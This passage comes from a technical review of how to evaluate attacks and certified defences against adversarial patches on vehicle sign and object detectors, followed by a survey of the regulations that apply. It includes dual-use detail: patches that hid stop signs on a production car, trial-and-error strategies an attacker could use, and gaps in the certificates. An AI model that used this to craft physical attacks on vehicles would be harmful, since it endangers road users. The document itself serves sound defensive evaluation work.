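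An attacker can also buy or rent the target car and try patches until one works. The tests on commercial cars took a little over two hours per car for 14 signs, two of them without patches. An attacker who ran the same tests on the vulnerable car would have found two patches that hid a stop sign in every run, and would have no reason to use the others. The relevant figure for this attacker is the best patch's 100% success rate, not the 6.67% average over all cars and patches. These patches would probably also work on other cars of the same model until the manufacturer changed the software.

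A white-box attack success rate (ASR) is a poor estimate of how often attacks would succeed on the road when the system is closed and hard to query, the attacker wants to hide a sign, and the car stores signs or checks the network's output against other information. It is still useful for finding weaknesses, because a developer can't know which substitute model or trial-and-error search will find the same patch. Developers who claim only black-box robustness don't need a low white-box ASR, but their tests should include attacks transferred from several models and repeated trials on the actual car.

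## Checking that the attack was strong enough

A low attack success rate (ASR) may only mean that the attacks were weak, whichever ones a developer runs. An evaluator can look for signs that an attack malfunctioned and try it on a system with a known weakness.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. Each contradicts something that should hold if the attack works properly.

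- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack can correct its course at every step, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a point where no small step improves the loss.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the extra knowledge should never hurt.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some inputs. With no limit, the attacker could replace the whole image with a picture of something else, so the success rate should be 100%.
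- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs where the gradient attack finds none. Even 100,000 random tries shouldn't beat a search that has a useful gradient to follow.
- A looser limit doesn't raise the success rate. The looser limit still allows every change that the tighter one did, so the best attack can only get better.

Some earlier results fit these patterns. In the stop-sign tests run alongside the OpenPilot experiments, random noise did more harm than Auto-PGD. The patches that Wu and colleagues optimised against AdROD got weaker when the attacker had more sample detectors.

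Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks input by input, because averages can hide cases where a gradient-free attack succeeds and a gradient attack fails. There should be very few of these. The comparison is less useful for randomised defences, because current gradient-free attacks also do poorly against them. For those defences, Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing the random choice at one value. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Once it works, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and check that the success rate starts to fall. For AdROD, this would mean attacking a single generated detector first.

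### A defence that showed none of the signs

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs might not cover every case, but developers of random defences began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence did not rely on obfuscated gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) present Parametric Noise Injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or intermediate values, and the network learns during training how much noise to add. Its developers had reported none of the five signs.

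Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained an image classifier with and without the noise. They attacked it with ten-step PGD, then added EOT with 25 random draws per step. The table gives accuracy under attack for one form of the defence.

| Largest change per pixel | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

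With the larger changes, the noise seemed to add almost ten points of accuracy, but under the better attack the noisy classifier's accuracy was six points lower than the ordinary one's. The remaining accuracy presumably came from adversarial training, not the noise.

The warning signs may not have revealed this because the noise made the gradient less accurate but not useless. Ten-step PGD still reduced the noisy classifier's accuracy more than a single-step attack did (to 60.60%, compared with 71.24%), as it should. Popovic and colleagues did not repeat the full set of checks and relied on the developers' report instead. They recommend adding an EOT attack to the list and warn that even the longer list may miss some cases.

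Researchers also apply such checks to object detectors. *Fluently Lying* (2026) attacks a detector called EMS-YOLO with small changes to whole COCO images. It argues that the detector does not mask its gradients, because white-box attacks had a strong effect and transferred attacks had almost none. It also reports that one measure of the damage changed steadily between a 10-step PGD attack and a 100-step Auto-PGD attack. Both results are reassuring, but Parametric Noise Injection shows that they can't rule out gradient masking. The measure was also still changing at 100 steps, so a longer attack might do more damage. The paper leaves the full AutoAttack package, query-based attacks and physical tests to future work.

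### Monitoring the attack while it runs

The five signs compare the final results of different attacks. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) instead monitors a single attack for six known faults. It has the same lead author as *ImageNet-Patch*.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
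| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the input | Average the gradient, as in EOT |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial input but returns a later one that doesn't work | Return the best input found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss is still improving at the end | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a substitute model but not the defended system | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
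| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on its changes | Change the loss |

Silent success is a simple programming mistake, but Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries.

To detect incomplete optimisation, they record the lowest loss so far, $\hat{L}$, after each of the $n$ steps. They then compute how much of the total improvement came in the last ten steps:

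$$D = \frac{\hat{L}^{(n-10)} - \hat{L}^{(n)}}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}}$$

Suppose the lowest loss is 4.0 at the start, 1.2 ten steps before the end and 1.0 at the end. Then $D$ is 0.2/3.0, or 6.7%. This is above the 1% threshold, so the evaluator should run the attack for longer.

Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven published defences. After they fixed the faults, accuracy under attack, measured on 100 images per defence, fell from 32–95% to 9% or less. No indicator triggered for an adversarially trained classifier with 48% accuracy, so the indicators do not flag every evaluation.

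One of the seven was a JPEG filter. Its developers said they couldn't attack it directly because it isn't differentiable, so they optimised their images against the classifier without the filter. This triggered the transfer-failure indicator on 78% of images. Pintor and colleagues added the filter to the attack with BPDA and aimed for confident mistakes, which lowered accuracy from 74% to about 1%.

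Many researchers use AutoAttack to meet the requirements of the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, credits the package with automatic convergence checks and a diverse set of attacks. But some of those attacks can still fail. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy to 3% against a defence that rejects suspicious images, while Auto-PGD with the DLR loss left accuracy at 68% because it couldn't avoid rejection.

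Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD, without any limit, on six newer defences. The attack failed on at least two of the ten images they tried for each defence, and they call these evaluations unreliable. They did not go on to break the six defences, so the published accuracies may still be roughly right. They also stress that an attack which triggers no indicator may still be weak, just as software that passes its tests may still contain bugs.

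They expect the indicators to work for any attack that uses gradient descent, which would include patch attacks. But a patch attack averages over random views of the scene, so the loss goes up and down even after the attack has stopped improving. An evaluator would probably need to measure the loss on a fixed set of views to apply the test for incomplete optimisation.

### Planting a weakness

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack itself. They alter the defended model so that an adversarial input certainly exists, then check whether the original attack can find one. They call this the binarization test, because the altered model has only two classes. For most defences, they did the following for each test image:

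1. They made 999 randomly changed copies of the image inside the attacker's limit, and one copy exactly at the limit.
2. They ran all the copies through the defended network and recorded the values that reached its last layer.
3. They replaced the last layer with a new one, trained to label the image and its 999 copies "inside" and the remaining copy "edge". If the new layer couldn't separate them perfectly, they skipped the image.
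4. They ran the original attack on the altered model and recorded whether it found any input within the limit that the model labelled "edge".

Step 4 always has a solution, because the edge copy is a solution. The attack's test score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and the attack passes if it scores at least 0.95. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried random inputs. If these succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to show whether the attack is strong.

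The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these 11. Sarkar and colleagues had proposed one of the two unbroken defences and reported 60.15% accuracy under attack. In the test, their attack found an adversarial input only 4% of the time, because a bug let some layers keep updating their statistics during the attack, which changed the model's behaviour. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the bug and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack got a perfect test score and lowered the accuracy of the real defence to 1% or less.

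All 13 evaluations were flawed, so 11 out of 13 is the share of flawed evaluations that the test caught, not an estimate of how common they are. In one of the two that passed, the attack aimed away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this because the altered model makes no mistakes on unattacked images. In the other evaluation that passed, random inputs succeeded more than 75% of the time.

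Evaluators can adjust the test's difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random inputs. The comparison is needed because any attack can pass a test that is easy enough. For one defence, a harder test lowered the scores of two attacks that had left the real defence with 32% and 8% accuracy, while the attack that had cut its accuracy to below 1% still passed every time.

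If an attack fails the test, this means only that the attack can't be used to support a claim that a defence is robust. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, even though they had drastically lowered the accuracy of the real defences.

Some defences add a step that rejects suspicious inputs, so an attack has to fool the classifier and avoid rejection. To test attacks on these defences, Zimmermann and colleagues redraw the edge copy until the rejection step accepts it. But the rejection step may accept almost everything in the altered problem, so an attack that ignores it could pass. They therefore add an inverted test, in which the planted input is one that the defence would normally reject and the attack succeeds only if it finds such an input. Passing both tests indicates that the attack takes the rejection step into account.

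The original attack on Yang and colleagues' defence ignored the rejection step and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack also made the network's internal representation of the altered image resemble that of an ordinary image. It scored 0.99 and lowered accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

Newer work on such defences follows the same principle. *Learning to Verify* (2026) argues that evaluators should attack the rejection step directly and report how often those attacks succeed. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) counts an attack as fully successful only if the classifier errs and the rejection step accepts the image. It uses BPDA and checks for masked gradients with a gradient-free attack of 1,000 queries. This second attack uses only the classifier's output, so it could not reveal masking in the rejection step.

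### A proposed version for stop signs

Zimmermann and colleagues designed their test for classifiers and for small changes spread over the whole image, and they ask developers of other defences to design their own versions. The version below, for a stop-sign detector protected by a patch filter, is a proposal, not an established test. In this example, the threat model allows a printed patch covering up to a tenth of the sign, and the filter paints over regions it flags as suspicious.

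1. The tester draws a random pattern of the allowed size and colours, and redraws it until the filter leaves it alone. This is the planted patch.
2. They paste it onto the sign in several hundred photographs taken from different distances and angles. They also prepare copies with a clean sign and copies with many other random patches.
3. They run all the photographs through the real filter and detector. They retrain only the detector's last layer, so that the sign's confidence falls below 0.3 with the planted patch and stays above 0.3 otherwise.
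4. They confirm on new photographs that the planted patch hides the sign.
5. They run the original attack on the altered system with its original settings. It succeeds if it finds any allowed patch that hides the sign about as often as the planted one does.

The tester would repeat this with perhaps 50 planted patches, and also try as many random patches as the attack tried. If the attack succeeded on only 6 of the 50 altered systems, an ASR of 4% on the real system would be almost no evidence of robustness. The 4% would be stronger evidence if the attack succeeded on 48 and random patches almost never worked.

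For the inverted version, the tester would plant a patch that the filter flags, then change the filter to leave flagged patches alone and paint over the others. The tester would have no reason to expect an attack that ignored the filter to succeed in both versions.

Two problems are likely. First, a new last layer may not be able to recognise the planted patch from every distance and angle. Retraining more layers would help, but it would also make the altered system less like the real one. Second, a single random pattern may be too hard for even a good attack to find. The tester could then start the attack from a blend of a grey patch and the planted one, chosen so that the detector only just finds the sign. An attack that fails even from that starting point probably has no usable gradient.

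Even a perfect score would leave much untested. An attack that finds the planted weakness in the detector's last layer might miss a real one in the filter, where a patch could, for example, make the filter paint over the sign itself. The test uses stored photographs, so it does not cover printing or the vehicle's camera, and it checks single frames without a tracker or a second sensor.

### Combining attacks input by input

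Evaluators who run several attacks often report the highest ASR as the worst case. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, shows that this can badly underestimate the danger. Suppose two attacks each hide the stop sign in a different half of four scenes:

| Scene | Attack A | Attack B | Better attack for the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden | Detected | Hidden |
| 2 | Hidden | Detected | Hidden |
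| 3 | Detected | Hidden | Hidden |
| 4 | Detected | Hidden | Hidden |
| Robustness | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Each attack on its own gives a robustness of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds every time. Let $f(a,x)$ be 1 if the system detects the sign in scene $x$ under attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. For $N$ scenes,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\min_{a} f(a,x) \;\le\; \min_{a}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} f(a,x)$$

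The left side, which is the figure to report, picks the best attack for each scene and then averages, while the right side averages first and then picks one attack for all scenes. The gap between them can approach 100 percentage points. If 100 attacks each succeed on a different one of 100 scenes, the highest ASR of any single attack is 1% and the combined ASR is 100%.

Croce and Hein combine AutoAttack's four attacks this way because attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images. The choice of attacks also matters. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) describes a program that builds a set of attacks by repeatedly adding the one that contributes most per extra step. Its sets gave a better evaluation than the best previously known for 29 of 45 leading defences from RobustBench.

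When combining results for printed patches, the evaluator should count each whole approach to a sign as one input, because an attacker can print a different patch for each sign but can't change it between frames. Suppose one patch hides the sign only beyond 15 metres and another only at closer range. Combining their results frame by frame would suggest that the sign stays hidden for the whole approach, which neither patch achieves. If the threat model allows only one design for all signs, such as a mass-produced sticker, the evaluator should report the highest single ASR.

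Goodfellow notes that the combined figure also assumes an attacker who can try many attacks before choosing one. This is realistic for an attacker who has a copy of the model and photographs of the sign, but less so for one who must fool a passing car in an unfamiliar scene. If the defence is random, a patch may look best through luck. Goodfellow suggests choosing the patch by its average success over several runs, and the evaluator should then measure its attack success rate (ASR) on new runs.

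### Curves of success against effort

An ASR describes an attack at one patch size and one amount of computation. Plotting the ASR against each can reveal faults that are not visible in a single value.

As the patch gets larger, the ASR should never fall, and it should eventually reach 100%. Suppose the ASR is 8% when the patch covers 5% of the sign, 21% at 10%, 17% at 20%, and 70% when it covers the whole sign. Both the dip and the final 70% point to a faulty attack. The ASR shouldn't dip even if a filter may find large patches more easily, because the attacker could print the extra area to look like the sign underneath. The final ASR should be 100% because an attacker who controls the sign's whole surface could make it look like something else.

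Carlini and colleagues describe a way to draw such a curve with less computation, by searching for the smallest successful change to each input. For patches, the evaluator would find the smallest one that hides each sign, then read off the share of signs hidden at every size. The median size is also a useful summary of how conspicuous a typical successful patch has to be.

The attack success rate (ASR) should level off as the number of optimisation steps increases, and doubling that number should not raise it. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks making small changes to whole images usually level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, though some have needed a million. They also advise starting from at least ten random points. A level curve alone does not show that the attack was strong enough, because an attack with a gradient of zero also produces a flat curve.

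A threat model can limit a black-box attacker's queries, but it should rarely limit a white-box attacker's steps, because few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. Black-box attacks sometimes need more than 100,000 queries. If the attack success rate is still rising at the last query, the final rate partly reflects the evaluator's query limit.

For a closed system, the evaluator should convert the number of queries into the time an attacker would need. The tests on commercial cars took about nine minutes per sign. At that pace, the 6,000 queries used against the vision-language models would take about 900 hours. An attacker who could run the camera unit indoors in front of a screen might need far less time, so the threat model should state whether the attacker can do this.

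## Mathematical guarantees against patches

An attack can pass all these checks and still miss the worst patch. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated set can change the system's output on a given input, so it doesn't depend on anyone's skill at finding attacks.

### An upper and a lower bound

Call a system's true robustness the share of test inputs on which no allowed patch succeeds. The share of inputs that survive the best attack found so far is an upper bound on it, and the share with a certificate is a lower bound:

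$$\text{certified share} \;\le\; \text{true robustness} \;\le\; \text{share surviving the best attack}$$

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) certified 62.1% of ImageNet test photographs against any square patch that fills 2% of the image. Without a patch, the defended classifier labelled 83.9% correctly. Its true accuracy under attack lies between these figures, because the certificate rules out anything lower and an attacker can always leave the photograph unchanged. An attack that cut accuracy to 70% would narrow the range to 62.1–70%. If an attack cut accuracy to 50%, either the patch was larger than the limit or the software didn't match the proof.

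Xiang and colleagues see no need to run adaptive attacks on a certified defence, because no attack can push accuracy below the certified figure. They are right about that lower bound, but attacks would still be useful for finding programming errors and for showing how the defence performs on photographs without a certificate.

### Two earlier methods

Chiang and colleagues, who broke the LGS and DW filters, also built the first certified patch defence. It assumes that each pixel under the patch could have any brightness from 0 to 1, then computes interval bounds, the lowest and highest values each part of the network could produce, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no patch in that place can change the label. Training a network for this takes a lot of computation, which limits the method to small networks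 and small images.

De-randomized smoothing, which Levine and Feizi published in the same year, classifies many small pieces of an image separately and takes a vote. If there are 32 pieces and a patch can touch at most 8 of them, a lead of more than 16 votes is safe, because each vote the patch switches can reduce the winner's lead by two. But classifying from small pieces is less accurate than classifying from the whole image.

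The table gives accuracy in percent from the comparison in *PatchCleanser*. The patch fills 2.4% of the image on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 47.8 | 30.8 | Too costly to run | Too costly to run |
| De-randomized smoothing | 83.9 | 56.2 | 44.4 | 14.0 |
| PatchCleanser | 98.7 | 89.1 | 83.9 | 62.1 |

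PatchCleanser does better mainly because it works with any image classifier, including the most accurate ones.

### PatchCleanser on a small grid

PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with blank masks and compares the classifier's predictions on the masked images. The attacker could put the patch anywhere, so for every possible location, at least one mask must cover the whole patch.

In an example with a 6 × 6 pixel image and a 2 × 2 patch, the masks are 3 × 3 pixels. Each mask starts at column 1, 3 or 4 and at row 1, 3 or 4, which makes nine masks. The table shows the check for the columns.

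| Columns under the patch | Columns under a mask that covers it |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1–3 |
| 2–3 | 1–3 |
| 3–4 | 3–5 |
| 4–5 | 3–5 |
| 5–6 | 4–6 |

The rows work the same way, so the nine masks cover all 25 possible patch positions. Masks only two pixels wide, placed side by side, would fail because a patch on columns 2–3 would stick out from under both neighbours. In general, if the patch is $p$ pixels wide and each mask starts at most $s$ pixels after the last one, the mask width $m$ must satisfy

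$$m \ge p + s - 1$$

A patch that sticks out to the right of one mask must then start at or after the next mask's starting point. In the example, $p = 2$ and $s = 2$, so $m$ must be at least 3.

Suppose the image shows a stop sign and the patch is on rows 3–4 and columns 3–4. Only the mask on rows 3–5 and columns 3–5 covers it completely. PatchCleanser makes one copy of the image with each mask and classifies every copy. The attacker might cause the other eight copies to be classified as "speed limit", but the copy with the covering mask contains no patch pixels and is classified as "stop".

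If all nine labels had matched, PatchCleanser would have returned that label. Since they don't, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority, adds each of the nine masks in turn, and classifies the image again. It accepts the minority label only if all nine new labels match it. Here the first mask already covers the patch, so all nine new labels are "stop", and PatchCleanser returns that label. If no minority label passes, it returns the majority label.

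The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. With nine masks, there are 45 different combinations to check, counting each mask paired with itself. If all 45 answers are correct, an attacker has no way to get a wrong label returned:

- The nine first-round answers can't all agree on a wrong label, because the covering mask gives the right one.
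- A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the added masks covers the patch and gives the right label.
- A wrong majority label can't win by default, because the right label would then be in the minority and would pass the second round.

This argument holds for any patch colours, however the attacker chose them, because the attacked image and the clean image are identical once the same mask covers the patch area in both.

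The normal setting uses 36 masks, so each certificate requires 666 combinations. Certification also needs the correct label, so it works only on labelled test images. On the road, the software can't determine whether a given image would have been certified. The 62.1% is an estimate for images like those in the test set, and Xiang and colleagues don't claim a guarantee for any single image outside it.

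PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per photograph in this setting. With fewer, larger masks, the time fell to 79 milliseconds and the certified share to 44.3%. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to a network's intermediate values instead of the image, so the early layers don't have to run again for every mask. Training the classifier to cope with masks can also improve the results, as in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023).

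*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give one image several labels, such as "car" and "pedestrian". This is closer to what a street scene requires, but a planner also needs the pedestrian's location.

### ObjectSeeker and boxes

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, adapted masking to detectors. ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts, and the detector runs once with each part blanked out, which makes 120 runs. Any line that doesn't cross the patch provides a mask that removes it, so the defence doesn't need to know the patch's size or shape. (The certificate still does, because nobody can prove robustness to a patch of unlimited size.)

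On the 6 × 6 grid, two vertical lines could run after columns 2 and 4. If the patch is on columns 1–2 and a car is on columns 5–6, the program can blank out columns 1–4 and leave the whole car visible. If the patch is on columns 3–4 and the car fills all six columns, the detector has to recognise the car from its first two or last two columns. If the patch and the car are both only on columns 3–4, every vertical mask that removes the patch also removes the car, and only a horizontal line could help.

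ObjectSeeker needs only one good box from an image without the patch, whereas PatchCleanser needs agreement between answers. ObjectSeeker's 120 runs produce many duplicate boxes, which it removes in two steps. It first discards a box from a masked image if a box of the same class from the unmasked image covers more than 60% of it, then merges similar boxes among those that remain. An attacker controls the unmasked image's boxes and could try to use the first step to remove the good box.

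The proof limits what the attacker can gain by this. Let $|b_m|$ be the area of the good box, $|b_m \setminus b_{gt}|$ the part of it outside the object's true box, and $|b_{gt}|$ the area of the true box. Any box that removes the good one must cover more than this share of the object:

$$\frac{0.6\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b_{gt}|}{|b_{gt}|}$$

Suppose the object has an area of 100 and the good box has an area of 50, with 5 outside the object. To replace the good box, the attacker's box must cover more than 30 of its area. At most 5 of that can lie outside the object, so the attacker's box must cover more than 25% of the object. The attacker can therefore only replace one detection of the object with another. ObjectSeeker certifies the object if, for every allowed patch position, some mask that removes the patch leaves a box for which this minimum share of the object is above a chosen threshold.

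### Certified rates and running time

The table shows the percentage of objects certified against one square patch that fills 1% of the image, with the YOLOR detector. "Far" means the patch is more than 10% of the image's width and height away from the object, and "over" means it is at least partly on the object. DetectorGuard, an earlier defence, uses a certified image classifier to look for objects that the detector has missed, and raises an alarm if it finds one. DetectorGuard doesn't guarantee that the object's class is correct.

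| Patch position | DetectorGuard, VOC | ObjectSeeker, VOC | ObjectSeeker with class, VOC | DetectorGuard, COCO | ObjectSeeker, COCO | ObjectSeeker with class, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 32.7 | 61.9 | 58.9 | 13.7 | 44.6 | 41.5 |
| Close | 25.1 | 49.8 | 46.7 | 8.0 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Over | 12.0 | 21.5 | 18.0 | 3.0 | 18.1 | 15.5 |

A patch stuck on a stop sign is in the "over" position, so the last row gives the relevant figures. They are low partly because 47.2% of objects in COCO are smaller than the patch, which could cover many of them.

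This also makes the figures hard to apply to road signs. A sign 40 pixels wide fills about 0.4% of a 640 × 640 image, so a 1% patch could hide it entirely. A patch covering a tenth of that sign would fill only 0.04%. A developer whose threat model limits the patch to a fraction of the sign's area would have to compute new certificates, and the certified rate might well be higher.

DetectorGuard raised false alarms on 5.2% of clean VOC images and 2.4% of clean COCO images. At 20 frames per second, even the lower rate would average about one false alarm every two seconds.

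ObjectSeeker hardly affects clean accuracy, but it is slow. Wu and colleagues found that it took 96.6 times as long to run as an undefended YOLO detector. The undefended detector ran at 66.9 frames per second on their embedded computer. If the same ratio holds on that computer, ObjectSeeker would need about 1.4 seconds per frame, during which a car at 30 mph travels 19 metres. Xiang and colleagues report 40 milliseconds per image with eight graphics processors and other optimisations. That is fast enough, but eight graphics processors are a lot of hardware for a car.

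Zheng and colleagues tested both certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, against patches from the T-SEA attack. With one patch and a YOLOv3 detector, AP for people was 32.20 without a defence, 68.50 with DetectorGuard and 69.16 with ObjectSeeker. NutNet, which has no certificate, reached 87.42. Adding a second patch lowered ObjectSeeker's AP only slightly, to 68.91, and lowered NutNet's to 84.04.

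These numbers suggest that NutNet is probably the better choice against existing patches. But the T-SEA patches were designed without taking the defences into account, so all these figures show performance against one weak attacker, and NutNet has no proven lower bound. Using AP may also put ObjectSeeker at a disadvantage, because AP counts a box as wrong if it overlaps too little with the true outline, while ObjectSeeker's certificate accepts a box around part of a person.

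### Attacks outside the certificate

A certificate holds only within its threat model. If the patch is larger than PatchCleanser's developer assumed, it may be too large for any mask to cover completely, and the proof no longer applies. The developer can choose larger masks, but the certified share of ImageNet images then falls to 46.1% for a patch of 64 × 64 pixels and 20.5% for one that fills a quarter of the image.

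Several small patches are harder to defend against than one large patch. PatchCleanser certified 63.2% of 500 photographs against one patch that filled 2% of the image, but only 45.8% against two that filled 1% each. ObjectSeeker's certified rate on VOC was 5.1% against two half-sized patches in the "over" position. This figure is not fully proven, because Xiang and colleagues checked only one in 2,500 possible pairs of positions.

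The method fails against patterns that cover the whole object, because any mask that removes the pattern also removes the object. Xiang and colleagues exclude such patches on the grounds that not even a person can detect an invisible object. That is reasonable for a board held in front of a pedestrian, but a human driver can still see a pedestrian in patterned clothing. Clothing patterns such as AdvTexture are therefore a realistic attack that these certificates do not cover.

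The proofs allow any pixel values inside the patch, so they cover a small pattern of projected light as well as a printed one. They don't cover light that falls on the whole sign, or a bright spot that makes the camera change its exposure and so alters every pixel. They also don't cover false LiDAR points.

ObjectSeeker's guarantee also covers only hiding attacks. The defense keeps every box from the unmasked image, so a patch can still create a false pedestrian and cause needless braking. In the main results, an object counts as detected if a box covers any part of it, even if that box fills the whole image. A variant that requires an IoU of at least 0.5 certified 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects, but only against patches far from the object.

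A developer could come closer to a guarantee about driving by certifying whole approaches instead of single photographs. In the earlier stop-sign example at 30 mph, the tracker needed four consecutive detections to start a track and dropped it after six consecutive misses. If a recorded approach to a clean sign has four certified frames in a row before the car must brake, and at least one in every six frames after that, no patch within the limits could block the detections needed to start and keep a track. The boxes would also have to be accurate enough for the tracker to match them and for the planner to judge the distance, which ObjectSeeker's certificate does not ensure for a patch on the sign.

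## What standards ask for and what assessors should demand

Certificates cover only a small part of what an attacker could do to a vehicle, so an assessor has to rely mainly on tests. Many countries already require vehicle makers by law to test their security measures, but the rules mostly don't specify whether a good score on stored patches is enough.

### UN Regulation 155

Many countries use type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the cybersecurity conditions for approval. The manufacturer must perform an "exhaustive risk assessment", protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing to verify the effectiveness of the security measures implemented". If the testing falls short, the authority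 must refuse approval. The authority also tests a sample of the measures itself, focusing on high risks.

It is unclear whether these duties extend to a patch on a stop sign. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a patch doesn't touch any component. The list of threats in its annex includes "Interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", but under the heading of external connectivity. A laser that sends false reflections to a LiDAR fits that description fairly well, but a patch doesn't, because the camera records the sign correctly and the error happens later, in the software.

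However, the manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk". Researchers have published patch attacks for years, and two of their patches hid a stop sign from a recent production car in every run. A manufacturer would struggle to argue that patch attacks are not a relevant risk.

Suppose the manufacturer accepts this and submits a score on a patch suite. The regulation prescribes no test method, so it doesn't rule the score out. But the test has to verify that a security measure is effective, and such a measure is meant to stop people who are trying to get past it. Patches made for other systems hardly test that. An authority that takes this view can refuse approval.

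Before the authority grants its first approval, it must also share its methods and minimum performance levels with the other authorities through a common database. If the authorities can't resolve a disagreement, a UN working group agrees on an interpretation that they must all follow. Adaptive testing could therefore become a general expectation without changing the regulation's text.

### Rules for automated driving

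The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets separate EU rules for fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles. Its main security requirement is that the driving system be "protected from unauthorised access in accordance with UN Regulation No 155", but an attacker can stick a patch on a sign without gaining access to the system.

The same rules define operational safety more broadly, to include missed detections, fog and rain, and "reasonably foreseeable misuse/errors by the vehicle occupants and other road users". An authority could argue that a patch is foreseeable misuse by another road user, but the examples suggest that the drafters were thinking of weather and accidents. A corruption suite is relevant evidence for fog and rain. The European Commission (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 to add specifications for automated valet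 parking.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't prescribe a particular test. The Act exempts AI in type-approved vehicles from most of its requirements, including Article 15, but the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules under the powers it used for the 2022 regulation.

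In June 2026, the UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval under a 1958 treaty. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a 1998 treaty, including the United States, and each member decides how to put it into national law. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, says the new framework is consistent with Regulation 155 on cybersecurity.

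Neither text is built around a fixed test. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March 2026 that they rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring of vehicles in use (session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists a valid safety case and the manufacturer's testing environment among the contents of the draft.

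This gives assessors room to demand adaptive tests, but it also lets manufacturers choose evidence that suits them. The rules are also still being worked out. In September 2026, the UK listed requirements in Regulation 185 that had no matching assessment provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The Netherlands has proposed moving further away from product testing. In a presentation dated October 2026, it suggested regulating AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's processes for data, development and change control, which would avoid AI tests for each product and new approvals for model updates. Process audits are useful, but they would be a poor substitute for product tests here. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, and most of the developers had carried out their own adaptive evaluations. An auditor who checked only that such an evaluation had taken place would have passed those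 developers.

### Engineering standards

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is also based on a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. UL 4600 leaves most details of information security to other standards, but it covers physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor. A safety case for a car that relies on a patch filter would need evidence that the filter works, and the assessor would have to judge whether a test suite score supports that claim.

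ISO/SAE 21434, the main engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to analyse threats and rate how feasible each attack is. One way to rate feasibility is to estimate the time, expertise, knowledge of the system and equipment the attacker would need. A threat model for adversarial patches has to state the same things. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, and ISO/IEC 24029 describes methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, including formal proofs. None of the three sets a pass mark for attacks on perception, and a developer could follow them all while still testing with a weak attack.

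### Two public programmes

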